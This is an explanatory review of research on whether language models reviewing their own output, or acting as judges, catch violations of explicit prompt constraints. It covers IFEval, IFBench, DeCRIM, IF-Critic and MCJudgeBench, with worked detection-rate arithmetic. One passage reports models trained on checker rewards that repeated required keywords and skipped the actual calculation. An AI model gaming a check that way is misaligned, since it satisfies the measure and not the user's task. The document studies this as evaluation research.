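# Whether a language model reviewing its own output catches violations of constraints stated in the prompt

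## What self-review is and how its reliability is measured

In self-review, a large language model examines its own output and reports or repairs the faults before anyone uses the text. The method is appealing because it needs no second model, human reader or further training, but its value depends on whether the model finds the faults. This can be measured quite exactly for violations of explicit constraints. An explicit constraint is a requirement stated in the prompt that the output either meets or breaks, such as a word limit, a banned term or a budget ceiling. A violation is a place where the output breaks such a constraint.

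*LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example. A real user asked an AI assistant for a holiday-themed Twitter post that promoted AI and made fun of humanity in a funny and mean tone, without using hashtags. Ferraz and colleagues gave the request to GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the small open model Mistral 7B. All four models ended their posts with hashtags, and GPT-4-Turbo used #NoTagNeeded.

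Now suppose (this part is invented) that someone asks GPT-4 to check whether its post is any good. It replies that the joke works, the tone is suitably mean and the holiday theme comes through, so the post can go out. Those remarks may well all be true, but the review has approved a post that breaks the one requirement anybody could verify at a glance.

### The loop

The standard early form of the procedure is Self-Refine, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built from three prompts and a single model M:

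1. **Generate.** M receives the request x with a task prompt and writes a first draft, y₀.
2. **Review.** M receives the request, the current draft yₜ and a feedback prompt, and writes feedback: fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ), where ‖ means that the texts are joined end to end.
3. **Stop or continue.** The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or when the feedback contains a stopping signal such as a high enough score.
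4. **Revise.** M receives the request with all earlier drafts and all earlier feedback, and writes yₜ₊₁. The loop then returns to the review.

Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. Their feedback prompts contained worked examples to get M to name a specific phrase to change and how to change it. They report an average improvement of about 20 percentage points over a single draft across seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

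The review prompt includes the request x, so the model can see the constraints when it reviews, but the loop doesn't require it to check them one by one. The review also determines when the loop stops. If the model wrongly finds no faults, the loop ends with the violation still in the text, and if it wrongly finds a fault, a sound draft is rewritten.

### Constraints that a program can check, and constraints that need judgement

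To score a reviewer, a researcher has to know which constraints the draft broke. For a ban on hashtags, a few lines of code can check this by searching the post for the character "#". Code that decides whether a constraint is met without using a model is called a checker program.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known set of constraints of this sort. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of constraint, including minimum and maximum word counts, forbidden words, a fixed number of bullet points, no commas and a required closing phrase. In November 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of the individual constraints but met every constraint in only 76.9% of the prompts.

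IFEval has since become too easy. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that by 2025 many models scored above 80% on it, including some with as few as two billion parameters. They suspected that developers had trained models on IFEval's 25 constraint types, so they wrote 58 new ones, each with its own checker, for a 300-prompt benchmark called IFBench. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires every word to have a prime number of letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%. A benchmark with many failures is also better for studying review, because researchers can measure how well a reviewer detects violations only on responses that contain them.

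Checker programs also make mistakes. If the prompt requires an email to end with a given phrase and the model puts the phrase in bold, a plain text comparison wrongly records a violation because of the asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore report both a strict and a loose score. For the loose score, the program also checks the response with the bold markers, the first line or the last line removed, in every combination, and accepts it if any version complies. They warn that this can miss real violations, since removing the first line can bring a response that is too long under its word limit.

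Sometimes the checking program tests something other than what the prompt requires. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) lists IFEval items with this problem. In one, the prompt required at least a certain number of paragraphs, but the program accepted only that exact number. Another required a joke written only in Swahili that had to contain the English words "thursday" and "amalgamation".

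Responses correctly marked "violated" can fail in quite different ways. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), which uses 36 program-checked constraints, classifies 5,267 failures by 15 models on a rule that forbids one letter of the alphabet. GPT-5.5 had 58 of these failures. In 50, it declined the task as infeasible and used the forbidden letter in its explanation; the other eight were real attempts in which the letter slipped through. Claude 4.7 Opus had 146 failures, of which 72 were such slips and another 46 broke the rule by restating it. So models of 2026 do still violate simple explicit constraints, but a raw failure count overstates how often they do so by oversight.

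No program can settle whether a post is funny and mean. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out such requirements because the standard behind "write with a funny tone" is unclear. Relevance to a theme is similarly hard to check with a program. For these requirements, researchers use people or a judge model, which is a model asked to give verdicts on outputs and has its own error rate. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) still distinguishes benchmarks by how they check outputs. IFEval and its successors rely on executable rules, while CFBench, a collection of realistic Chinese requests, relies mainly on a model working through a checklist.

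The judgement cases matter because they are common in real requests. Ferraz and colleagues estimate that 30% of real requests to assistants contain at least one constraint. They broke 302 such requests into 1,055 constraints, about three and a half each, and only 6.3% of these fell under IFEval's 25 types. A program can still easily check some of the others, as the hashtag ban shows. Ferraz and colleagues also collected two independent human labels for each of 982 constraints in a related test set and added their own. They had to re-examine 28.3% of the cases because the people and the GPT-4 models did not all agree. When the correct answer is this hard to establish, part of a reviewer's measured error comes from errors in the labels.

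### Compliance is a relation between two texts

A reader can judge whether a text is coherent without seeing the request, but checking whether it complies requires finding the requirement in the prompt, finding the part of the output it applies to, and comparing the two. The hashtag case is difficult because a Twitter post with hashtags looks normal to someone who reads only the draft.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained models with a reward for satisfying programs that check constraints, then had GPT-4.1 rate how well the responses answered the prompt with the constraint removed. The trained models met more constraints than before but got lower ratings. In an extreme case, a model asked to calculate a flower shop's profit and include certain keywords repeated the keywords in bold and did no calculation. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) found a milder version of this in two small models,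 Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They obeyed simple bans, such as no commas or no use of "the", in 94% and 96% of responses on average, but the responses that obeyed were of lower quality. A high quality rating is therefore weak evidence that a response met its constraints.

### Measuring a reviewer

The main measure is the detection rate, the share of real violations that the reviewer reports. Papers usually call it recall or sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of met constraints that the reviewer reports as violated. Precision is the share of reported violations that are real.

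Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a reviewer's reliability because drafts meet most constraints. If drafts meet 920 of 1,000 constraints and break 80, a reviewer that passes everything is 92% accurate but detects no violations. A reviewer with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% catches 48 of the 80 violations and wrongly flags 46 of the 920 met constraints. It gives 922 correct verdicts, so its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 92.2%.

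| | Passes everything | Detects 60%, false alarms 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| Detection rate | 0% | 60% |
| Precision | undefined (no reports) | 51% |
| Macro F1 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The two reviewers have nearly the same accuracy, but macro F1 distinguishes them. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and detection rate (R), 2PR/(P + R), so it is low whenever either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 for the verdict "violated" and the F1 for the verdict "met", which is computed by treating "met" as the thing to be found. The reviewer that passes everything has an F1 of 0.96 on "met" and, by convention, 0 on "violated".

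Ferraz and colleagues chose macro F1 as their main measure for this reason. In their test set, 81.4% of the constraints were met. As a baseline for the real judges, they included a hypothetical one that always answers "satisfied", which would be 81.4% accurate but have a macro F1 of about 0.45.

Madaan and colleagues found almost no benefit from Self-Refine on mathematics problems, and noted that ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of instances. ChatGPT's first answers were right 74.8% of the time. If both figures describe the same problems, about 25% of the answers were wrong and ChatGPT objected to at most 6% of all answers, so it cannot have caught more than a quarter of the errors.

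### From single verdicts to whole drafts

A user normally wants a draft that meets every constraint, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of constraints. In an example with invented numbers, a prompt has ten constraints, the draft meets each with probability 0.92, and the reviewer has the same 60% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate as above. We assume that breaking one constraint doesn't change the chance of breaking another, and that the reviewer's mistakes are also independent of one another.

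- All ten constraints are met in 0.92¹⁰ of drafts, or about 43%.
- The reviewer passes a single constraint either because it is met and there is no false alarm (0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874) or because it is broken and the reviewer misses it (0.08 × 0.40 = 0.032). Together that is 0.906. It clears the whole draft with probability 0.906¹⁰, about 37%.
- A draft is both compliant and cleared with probability 0.874¹⁰, about 26%.

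Roughly 70% (26/37) of the cleared drafts are compliant, and about 30% still contain a violation. That is a real improvement on the unreviewed drafts, 57% of which contain one, but most people would expect fewer violations in drafts described as "checked".

False alarms barely affect the share of bad drafts among those the reviewer clears, which would be 29% instead of 30% without them. They do waste effort, because the reviewer sends back about 40% of the fully compliant drafts. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 90%, with false alarms still at 5%, lowers the share of bad drafts among the cleared ones to about 9%.

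IFEval results allow a rough check of the independence assumption for generation. Ferraz and colleagues count an average of about 1.4 constraints per IFEval prompt. GPT-4 satisfied 83.6% of constraints, so if violations were independent it would fully satisfy about 78% of prompts (0.836^1.4). It fully satisfied 76.9%. For the weaker PaLM 2 S, the same calculation gives 44%, against a measured 43.1%. With so few constraints per prompt, these results are weak evidence about lists of ten. If violations cluster in a few bad drafts, more drafts will be clean than the 43% in the example. If the reviewer's misses cluster, for instance because it overlooks the same paragraph of the prompt each time, its approval is weaker evidence that a draft is clean than the example suggests.

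### The early hope and the early doubts

Self-review assumes that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This was plausible because people often find checking easier than writing. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the hypothesis to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which compared how well a model produces answers, tells good answers from bad, and describes the flaws.

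The best-known evidence against self-review comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Models answered a question, reviewed the answer, and answered again, with no outside information. On 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The first drop amounts to only eight answers. It is harder to attribute GPT-3.5's result on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, to chance, because its accuracy on the full 1,221 questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. Earlier studies had reported gains, but Huang and colleagues found that some had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never reconsidered a right answer. When they did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%, because the answer key prevented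 the false alarms that had caused the earlier drop.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field up to May 2024 and identified producing feedback as the bottleneck. Models could generally revise well when given reliable feedback, but no study had convincingly shown a prompted model producing that feedback itself, except in tasks where checking is unusually easy, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can verify one at a time.

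These findings concern models that are now several generations old, and mostly reasoning tasks, where the reviewer has to work out the right answer before it can see that the given one is wrong. Later work has not removed the doubt. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions that followed stated rules, and found that 80.8% of categorised failures recurred in the same category on the second attempt. Separate judge models had already pointed out which items failed, so the study tested whether models could repair their failures but did not test whether they could detect them.

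Explicit constraints should be among the easy cases for self-review, because they come as a list and a program can often verify them. Kamoi and colleagues name one such task, writing text that contains a set of given words, as a place where self-correction should work. Madaan and colleagues had reported a large gain on it, with ChatGPT's coverage of the required words rising from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues reran the task with GPT-3.5 and noticed that the original first prompt had not clearly said that all the words must appear. When they added that instruction, the first draft alone reached 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered coverage to 75.1%. The score measures reviewing and rewriting together, so it does not show whether the reviews overlooked missing words or the rewriting removed words that had been there.

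## How accurately models judge a single constraint

In the smallest step of a review, a judge model receives the prompt x, the output y and a named constraint r, and answers 1 if the output meets the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, write this verdict as j = Judge(x ⊕ y ⊕ r), where ⊕ joins the texts into one input. The judge doesn't have to find the constraint in the prompt or fix violations. In most tests it reads text that another model wrote, so the results exclude any effect of a model judging its own writing. A model that misjudges a named constraint in someone else's text will probably do no better when reviewing a whole draft of its own.

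### EvalJudge and the judges of 2024

EvalJudge is a test set made up of the 982 constraints that Ferraz and colleagues labelled, 81.4% of which were met. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, wrote the responses. Two groups of crowdworkers supplied the independent labels, and the table shows how these scored against the final labels. The results are dated, but they give a baseline for later judges. In the table, "violation F1" is the F1 for the verdict "violated".

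| Judge | Macro F1 | Violation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, first group | 0.851 | 0.759 |
| Crowdworkers, second group | 0.800 | 0.669 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one constraint at a time, reasoning first | 0.790 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, one constraint at a time, verdict only | 0.726 | 0.548 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, all constraints together, reasoning first | 0.720 | 0.485 |
| Mistral 7B, one constraint at a time, reasoning first | 0.537 | 0.219 |
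| Always "satisfied" | 0.449 | 0 |
| Always "not satisfied" | 0.157 | 0.314 |

Mistral's violation F1 is lower than a judge would get by labeling every constraint violated. Mistral also wrote some of the responses, so its score is partly based on judging its own text. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better, scoring 0.166 when it gave only a verdict.

The three GPT-4-Turbo rows show the separate effects of two changes to the procedure. When the model gave its reasoning, judging constraints one at a time raised violation F1 from 0.485 to 0.655. When it judged constraints one at a time, asking for the reasoning before the verdict raised F1 by less, from 0.548 to 0.655.

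F1 mixes missed violations with false alarms. The two can be separated, though, because the F1 for "violated" and the F1 for "met" count the same wrong verdicts. Let C be the number of violations caught, K the number of met constraints correctly passed, E the number of wrong verdicts and N the total. Then:

- F1(violated) = 2C / (2C + E)
- F1(met) = 2K / (2K + E)
- C + K + E = N

GPT-4-Turbo's best result implies an F1 of 0.925 on met constraints. Solving the equations gives about 121 wrong verdicts, with the model catching about 115 of the 183 violations (63%) and wrongly flagging about 7% of the met constraints. The best judge of 2024 was therefore about as good as the second, weaker group of crowdworkers, who caught about 62% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 5% of the met constraints.

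The human labelers also disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.44 between the two groups of crowdworkers. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.61 when Ferraz and colleagues included their own labels. The researchers attributed the disagreement to constraints that are subjective, ambiguous or made up of several smaller ones. The same uncertainty affects every later test that relies on human labels.

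### Later judges on text with natural violations

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *IF-CRITIC*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model specifically to judge constraints and compared it with general models. Their four test sets contained 5,335 constraints, of which 1,275 were violated. For each instruction, two models from a pool of six of varying ability wrote responses, and they were not told to violate any constraints. Human annotators labelled three of the sets. A checker program labelled the fourth, which came from Multi-IF, a multilingual extension of IFEval.

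Wen and colleagues report F1 scores, from which the rates below are approximated using the calculation above. The general models judged one constraint at a time, while IF-Critic judged the whole list at once, as it was trained to do.

| Judge | Detection, human-labelled sets | False alarms | Detection, program-checked set | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78% | 9% | 93% | 5% |
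| o4-mini | 66% | 7% | 90% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 5% | 78% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 26% | 2% | 46% | 3% |
| IF-Critic (14B) | 75% | 6% | 84% | 5% |

The judges differ far more in how many violations they catch than in how often they raise false alarms. Qwen-2.5-72B, a large open model from 2024, missed about three quarters of the violations in the human-labelled sets. Gemini-3-Pro and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer, missed far fewer. Although IF-Critic is a small model, it caught almost as many violations as Gemini-3-Pro and raised fewer false alarms, so it seems that specific training can improve how well a model judges constraints.

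The 2024 advice to judge constraints one at a time doesn't hold for every model. When Wen and colleagues gave the judges the whole list at once, GPT-4.1's average F1 fell from 0.794 to 0.771 and Qwen's from 0.668 to 0.641. But the scores of two reasoning models rose, o4-mini's from 0.832 to 0.849 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.796 to 0.815. Gemini-3-Pro's score hardly changed. Wen and colleagues suggest that judging several constraints at once is harder, but that long reasoning lets a model use the relations between them. They didn't test that explanation separately.

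*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark by largely the same team, includes a human baseline. It contains 6,011 responses by 16 models to 842 instructions, some of which were conversations and others of which had a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). Human reviewers reached a violation F1 of 0.744, compared with 0.681 for Gemini-3-Pro, 0.610 for GPT-5.1 and 0.496 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Because the responses met 74.6% of the constraints, a judge that marked every constraint as violated would score about 0.41. Llama-3.3-70B (0.335) and Qwen-2.5-72B (0.251) scored lower than that.

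The calculation is rougher here because the published scores are averages over three kinds of instruction. It suggests that Gemini-3-Pro, one of the strongest judges available at the end of 2025, caught about 60% of the violations and the human reviewers about 68%, each with false alarms on about 5% of the met constraints. They were judging ordinary model output with a wide range of constraints.

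Pan and colleagues focused on disputed cases. They had four judge models check whole lists of constraints and discarded every item on which all four agreed. The judges then rechecked each remaining constraint individually, and the items on which they now agreed became the "easy" set of 2,034. For the rest, two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The items on which those two agreed became the "hard" set of 1,452.

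On the hard set, GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, had a balanced accuracy of 56.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 55.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met and on violated constraints, so guessing gives 50% and both models did little better than that. GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% and Gemini-3-Pro 83.0%. The highest score was 84.8%, from o3, which had helped to set the labels. People who checked a sample of 160 labels from both sets agreed with 85.0% of them, so Gemini-3-Pro's score is close to the highest that these labels can meaningfully measure.

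### Three possible verdicts, and how stable they are

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) adds a third label, "partial", to the "met" and "violated" that most benchmarks use. It applies when a response clearly satisfies part of a constraint. The benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 constraints. The responses came from a small model, Qwen3-4B, because stronger models would have produced too few violations to study. The human labels were 555 "yes" (met), 33 "partial" and 65 "no" (violated).

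Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning had the best macro F1 over the three labels, at 0.637. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had 0.616, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.598 and the small Llama 3.2 3B 0.441. These scores are lower than the earlier ones partly because a three-way choice is harder and because macro F1 counts each label equally, however rare.

Accuracy is again a weak measure, because a judge that always answered "yes" would be right on 555 of 653 constraints, or 85.0%. Only three of the eleven configurations that Lee and colleagues tested did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 85.8%, and one of the other two was Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough to run on modest hardware.

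Lee and colleagues also measured whether a judge gives the same verdict each time. They asked each model the same question five times, with the usual randomness in its answers, and measured the share of constraints on which at least one verdict differed. That share was 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, 14.7% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning and 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B. Reasoning raised macro F1 for all four models they tested with and without it, but made three of them less consistent across runs.

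Rewording and reformatting had smaller effects. With the randomness switched off, the team reordered the constraints, changed their formatting or rearranged the sections of the judging prompt. This altered 2.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 8.6% of those from GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Rewriting the response without changing its compliance altered 4.0% of Gemini's verdicts and 7.3% of GPT-5.2's. These changes corrected errors about as often as they introduced them, which is consistent with some constraints being borderline, so that the verdict can easily go either way.

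For most models, verdicts were least stable on instructions with only two constraints. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer list gives the requirements in more detail, while a short one may leave the line between "yes", "partial" and "no" less clear. The proprietary judges were often least stable under rewording when judging faithfulness, meaning whether the response sticks to the material supplied. Some were also unstable on factual accuracy. These breakdowns measure only whether the verdicts were consistent, not whether they were correct.

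### Why one test finds judges reliable

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) reach a much more favourable conclusion. Their benchmark follows long conversations and relies on a judge model, so they first tested four candidates for that role. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks. For each pair, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash were each told to write one answer that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. The candidate judges then had to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

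| Judge | Correct on answers meant to satisfy | Correct on answers meant to violate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 84.9% | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 87.9% | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3% | 98.8% | 93.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% | 94.9% |

All four are open models, and all of them detected at least 98% of the violations. Nothing in the other tests comes close.

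An obvious explanation is that a model told to violate a constraint does so thoroughly. If it is told to break a rule requiring all capital letters, it will write an ordinary paragraph, whereas a model trying to comply might slip into lower case once near the end. Pan and colleagues raise this objection to artificial failures in general, so they used only natural ones.

Two of the judges appear in both studies. SEQUOR has equal numbers of satisfying and violating answers, so its overall score can be compared with a balanced accuracy. gpt-oss-120b scored 93.6% in SEQUOR, 89.6% on Pan and colleagues' easy set and 75.9% on their hard set. Qwen3-235B scored 91.5%, 89.9% and 63.9% on the same three sets. The scores drop as expected, but some of the drop comes from how Pan and colleagues selected their items, because they had already removed those on which their judges agreed at once.

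Other results suggest more directly that judges have trouble with slight violations. In MCJudgeBench, most judges labeled partly satisfied constraints "yes" more often than "partial". In IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues found that judges did worse as the responses got better, which makes sense if better responses fail in smaller ways.

Deliberate violations can't fully explain the high accuracy, because Gemini-3-Pro and o4-mini also caught 93% and 90% of the natural violations in the program-checked set of the IF-Critic comparison. That set and SEQUOR both have clear constraints. Canaverde and colleagues filtered SEQUOR's constraints for objectivity, keeping one only if three judge models agreed in at least 70% of the contexts tried. This filter removes constraints such as "Write a creative response". The three models, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and the standard Qwen3-235B, were also candidates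 in the judge test, so they were tested on constraints they had already shown they could agree on.

None of these benchmarks gives one judge both deliberate and accidental violations of the same constraints, as a clean test would. The evidence shows at most that current judges are reliable when the constraint is precise and the violation is obvious.

### Counts, bans, partial breaches and vague wording

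**Counts.** Wen and colleagues illustrate IF-Critic with a request for three points on how students can promote traditional culture, each at most 12 words long. In the English version, the points have 14, 14 and 15 words. None of them looks long, so a reader who doesn't count will miss the violations. Counting is hard for models, probably in part because they process text in chunks that don't line up with words or letters.

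Measuring length with a script made IF-Critic a more accurate judge. One model identified the length constraints and the passages they applied to, a script measured those passages, and DeepSeek-R1 used the measurements to revise its critiques before IF-Critic was trained on them. Without this measurement and revision step, IF-Critic's average F1 on the program-checked set fell from 0.895 to 0.825, a larger change than any other single filtering step made on that set. Wen and colleagues note that an earlier version of IF-Critic judged other checkable constraints well but did poorly on length.

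**Bans.** A judge can confirm that a required word is present by finding it once, but it has to examine the entire text to confirm that something is absent. One MCJudgeBench item, for example, requires two sentences without the letter "e", so the judge has to check every letter. The response was "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The first sentence complies, but the second contains the letter four times.

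The evidence that judges fail on bans is thinner than the evidence on counting. Ferraz and colleagues noticed that models struggle with negations, but they were describing models that write responses, not models that judge them. The high detection rates on Multi-IF suggest that reasoning models can judge bans on particular words reasonably well, although those rates cover several constraint types together.

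**Partial breaches.** Suppose a prompt requires each of five sections to open with a question, and only the first four do. The output violates the constraint, because the rule applies to every section. But a judge that looks at the first few sections will find no breach, and one that weighs the evidence will find four cases in favour and one against. The judges in MCJudgeBench tended to give full credit to this sort of output, even though the prompt told them to be strict and offered "partial" as an answer. They judged outright violations more accurately, but still clearly less accurately than constraints that the response had met.

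In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested marketing texts and memos against requirements that included vaguely worded ones, such as "Use precise and unambiguous language". GPT-4o-mini judged the eight requirements that a program couldn't check. On 250 responses, its agreement with two experts was 0.82 and 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the experts. Purpura and colleagues take the judge's agreement with the experts as a sign of high reliability.

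The judge scored responses from 1 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as compliance. For six of the eight requirements, it passed at least 92% of the responses from every model tested, including small ones. These requirements may be that easy to meet, but when almost every response passes, high agreement is as weak a measure of the judge as plain accuracy. In *IF-RewardBench*, judges also had more trouble with style and situational constraints than with objective ones.

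Sometimes a constraint's wording doesn't make clear what counts as compliance. Another MCJudgeBench item asks for an age rating for a violent video game, followed by an explanation of no more than 50 characters with no emotional attitude. The response was only "R-rated". The annotators marked both the length limit and the ban on emotion as violated because there was no explanation. A literal reader could argue that a missing explanation doesn't exceed 50 characters. A judge that took this view would lose two points, though the disagreement is arguably about convention.

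### Leniency and strictness

The weakest judges are clearly lenient. On EvalJudge, the small models Vicuna and Zephyr behaved much like the baseline that always answers "satisfied". The four test sets in the IF-Critic comparison contained 1,275 violations. The calculated rates imply that Qwen-2.5-72B reported only about 490, including false alarms, while GPT-4.1 reported about 960.

Reasoning models don't show the same uniform bias. In that comparison, o4-mini reported about 1,200 violations and Gemini-3-Pro about 1,380, slightly more than there were. GPT-5.2 without reasoning was often too strict in *MCJudgeBench*. It judged 77.5% of the constraints correctly, or about 506 of 653. The responses broke or only partly met 98 constraints, so at least 49 of its roughly 147 errors were on constraints that the response had fully met. Gemini-3-Pro was somewhat lenient in *IF-RewardBench*, where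 it flagged roughly 19% of the constraints, while the responses had broken 25%.

SEQUOR's judges also look strict, since they rejected between 9% and 15% of the answers meant to comply. Some of those rejections may have been correct, because strong models sometimes break a constraint they have been told to follow. Canaverde and colleagues counted an answer as compliant if they had told the model writing it to comply, and they checked only a subset by hand.

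### How much of the gap to people remains

Models have become much better at judging precise constraints. In 2024, Ferraz and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 0.629 for GPT-4 judging Mistral's answers to IFEval prompts. On Multi-IF, o4-mini reached 0.925 and Gemini-3-Pro 0.930. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the responses and language differed between the two tests, but those differences alone can't explain a gap of about 0.3.

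Improvement between older and newer models is harder to see on constraints that require human judgment. On EvalJudge, GPT-4-Turbo had a violation F1 of 0.655, just below the weaker group of crowdworkers and about 0.10 below the stronger group. In *IF-RewardBench*, Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.681, about 0.06 below the human reviewers, and GPT-5.1 was 0.13 below them. *IF-RewardBench* may well be harder, and its annotators had passed a proficiency test, so comparing the two gaps doesn't measure progress directly. The newest judges in these tests are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all available by March 2026. Only MCJudgeBench tests them as judges, and it gives no human score for comparison.

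## General review compared with a constraint-by-constraint check

A judge given a single named constraint is told what to look for, but a model reviewing a whole draft often isn't, because people tend to ask for something like "check this and improve it". The model then does a general review, judging whether the text is good, coherent or correct without checking it against named constraints. In a constraint-by-constraint review, the model lists the constraints and gives a verdict on each. This probably catches more violations with capable models, but it adds two tasks, making the list and judging every item on it, and a weak model can fail at both.

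### Specific and generic feedback in 2023

Madaan and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind by varying the feedback step of Self-Refine. They compared its standard, specific feedback, such as "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop", with generic feedback, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and with having the model revise its draft without any feedback.

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
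|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

ChatGPT did the first two tasks and GPT-3.5 did the third. Specific feedback scored best on all three tasks, but its lead over generic feedback was small except on sentiment reversal. Sentiment reversal is the task most like following an explicit constraint, because a text that should have become negative but is still positive has failed.

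The comparison is only loosely about constraints, though. In the sentiment and acronym tasks, people or GPT-4 picked the output they preferred, so those scores don't measure violations. The reviewer also didn't have a list of constraints to check in any version. A side experiment on mathematics is more informative. Self-Refine had gained almost nothing on mathematics, but gained more than 5 points once an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong. The model could evidently revise some wrong answers if something else identified them.

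### Listing, judging and repairing in DeCRIM

In 2024, Ferraz and colleagues tested the idea directly on constraints. Their procedure, DeCRIM (short for "decompose, critique and refine"), uses Mistral 7B as the writer:

1. Mistral answers the request.
2. A decomposer lists the constraints in the request.
3. A critic gives a verdict on each constraint in turn, writing out its reasoning first.
4. If the critic reports a violation, Mistral receives the request, its previous answer and the critic's remarks, and rewrites the answer. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the critic reports no violations or ten rounds have passed.

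Mistral either did every step itself or got help with the list of constraints or the verdicts on whether the response met them. People had verified the better list. The better verdicts came from a copy of Mistral trained on GPT-4-Turbo's reasoning about constraints, then from GPT-4, and then from the strongest critic available for each dataset. That critic was a lenient version of the benchmark's own checker program for IFEval, and GPT-4-Turbo for RealInstruct, the team's set of 302 real requests.

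Ferraz and colleagues also ran ordinary Self-Refine, which is the general review in this comparison. Their baseline was Mistral without review, with the sentence "Make sure to follow all the provided constraints" added to the prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which the answer met every constraint and the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Who lists the constraints | Who judges them | RealInstruct | IFEval |
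|---|---|---|---|
| No review (baseline) | | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| No list (Self-Refine) | Mistral | 77.2% (+0.4) | 59.5% (−0.6) |
| Mistral | Mistral | 75.2% (−1.6) | 60.1% (0.0) |
| Mistral | Trained Mistral | 80.5% (+3.7) | 60.8% (+0.7) |
| Correct list | Mistral | 78.5% (+1.7) | 62.3% (+2.2) |
| Correct list | Trained Mistral | 82.4% (+5.6) | 64.9% (+4.8) |
| Correct list | GPT-4 | not run | 68.2% (+8.1) |
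| Correct list | Strongest critic | 93.7% (+16.9) | 80.4% (+20.3) |

When Mistral worked alone, neither kind of review was useful, and the differences were tiny. On RealInstruct, +0.4 points amounts to one prompt and −1.6 to five. Ferraz and colleagues report each configuration at its best round, so the figures, if anything, overstate how well the reviews worked.

Checking the constraints one at a time didn't help because Mistral judged them badly, as its EvalJudge scores had shown, and more judgments meant more chances for error. Ferraz and colleagues say the poor feedback led to good answers being rewritten and bad ones being left alone. The RealInstruct results fit this explanation. With Mistral in both roles, the share of individual constraints met rose by 0.3 points, while the share of fully compliant answers fell. The rewriting must therefore have fixed some violations and introduced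 others into answers that had met every constraint.

The configurations make it possible to split Mistral's failures among the three jobs. Starting from Mistral doing everything, we can swap in the correct list, then the strongest critic, and see how much of the distance to 100% each swap covers:

| | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral does everything | 75.2% | 60.1% |
| Gained from a correct list | 3.3 points | 2.2 points |
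| Gained from correct verdicts as well | 15.2 points | 18.1 points |
| Still failing after repair | 6.3 points | 19.6 points |

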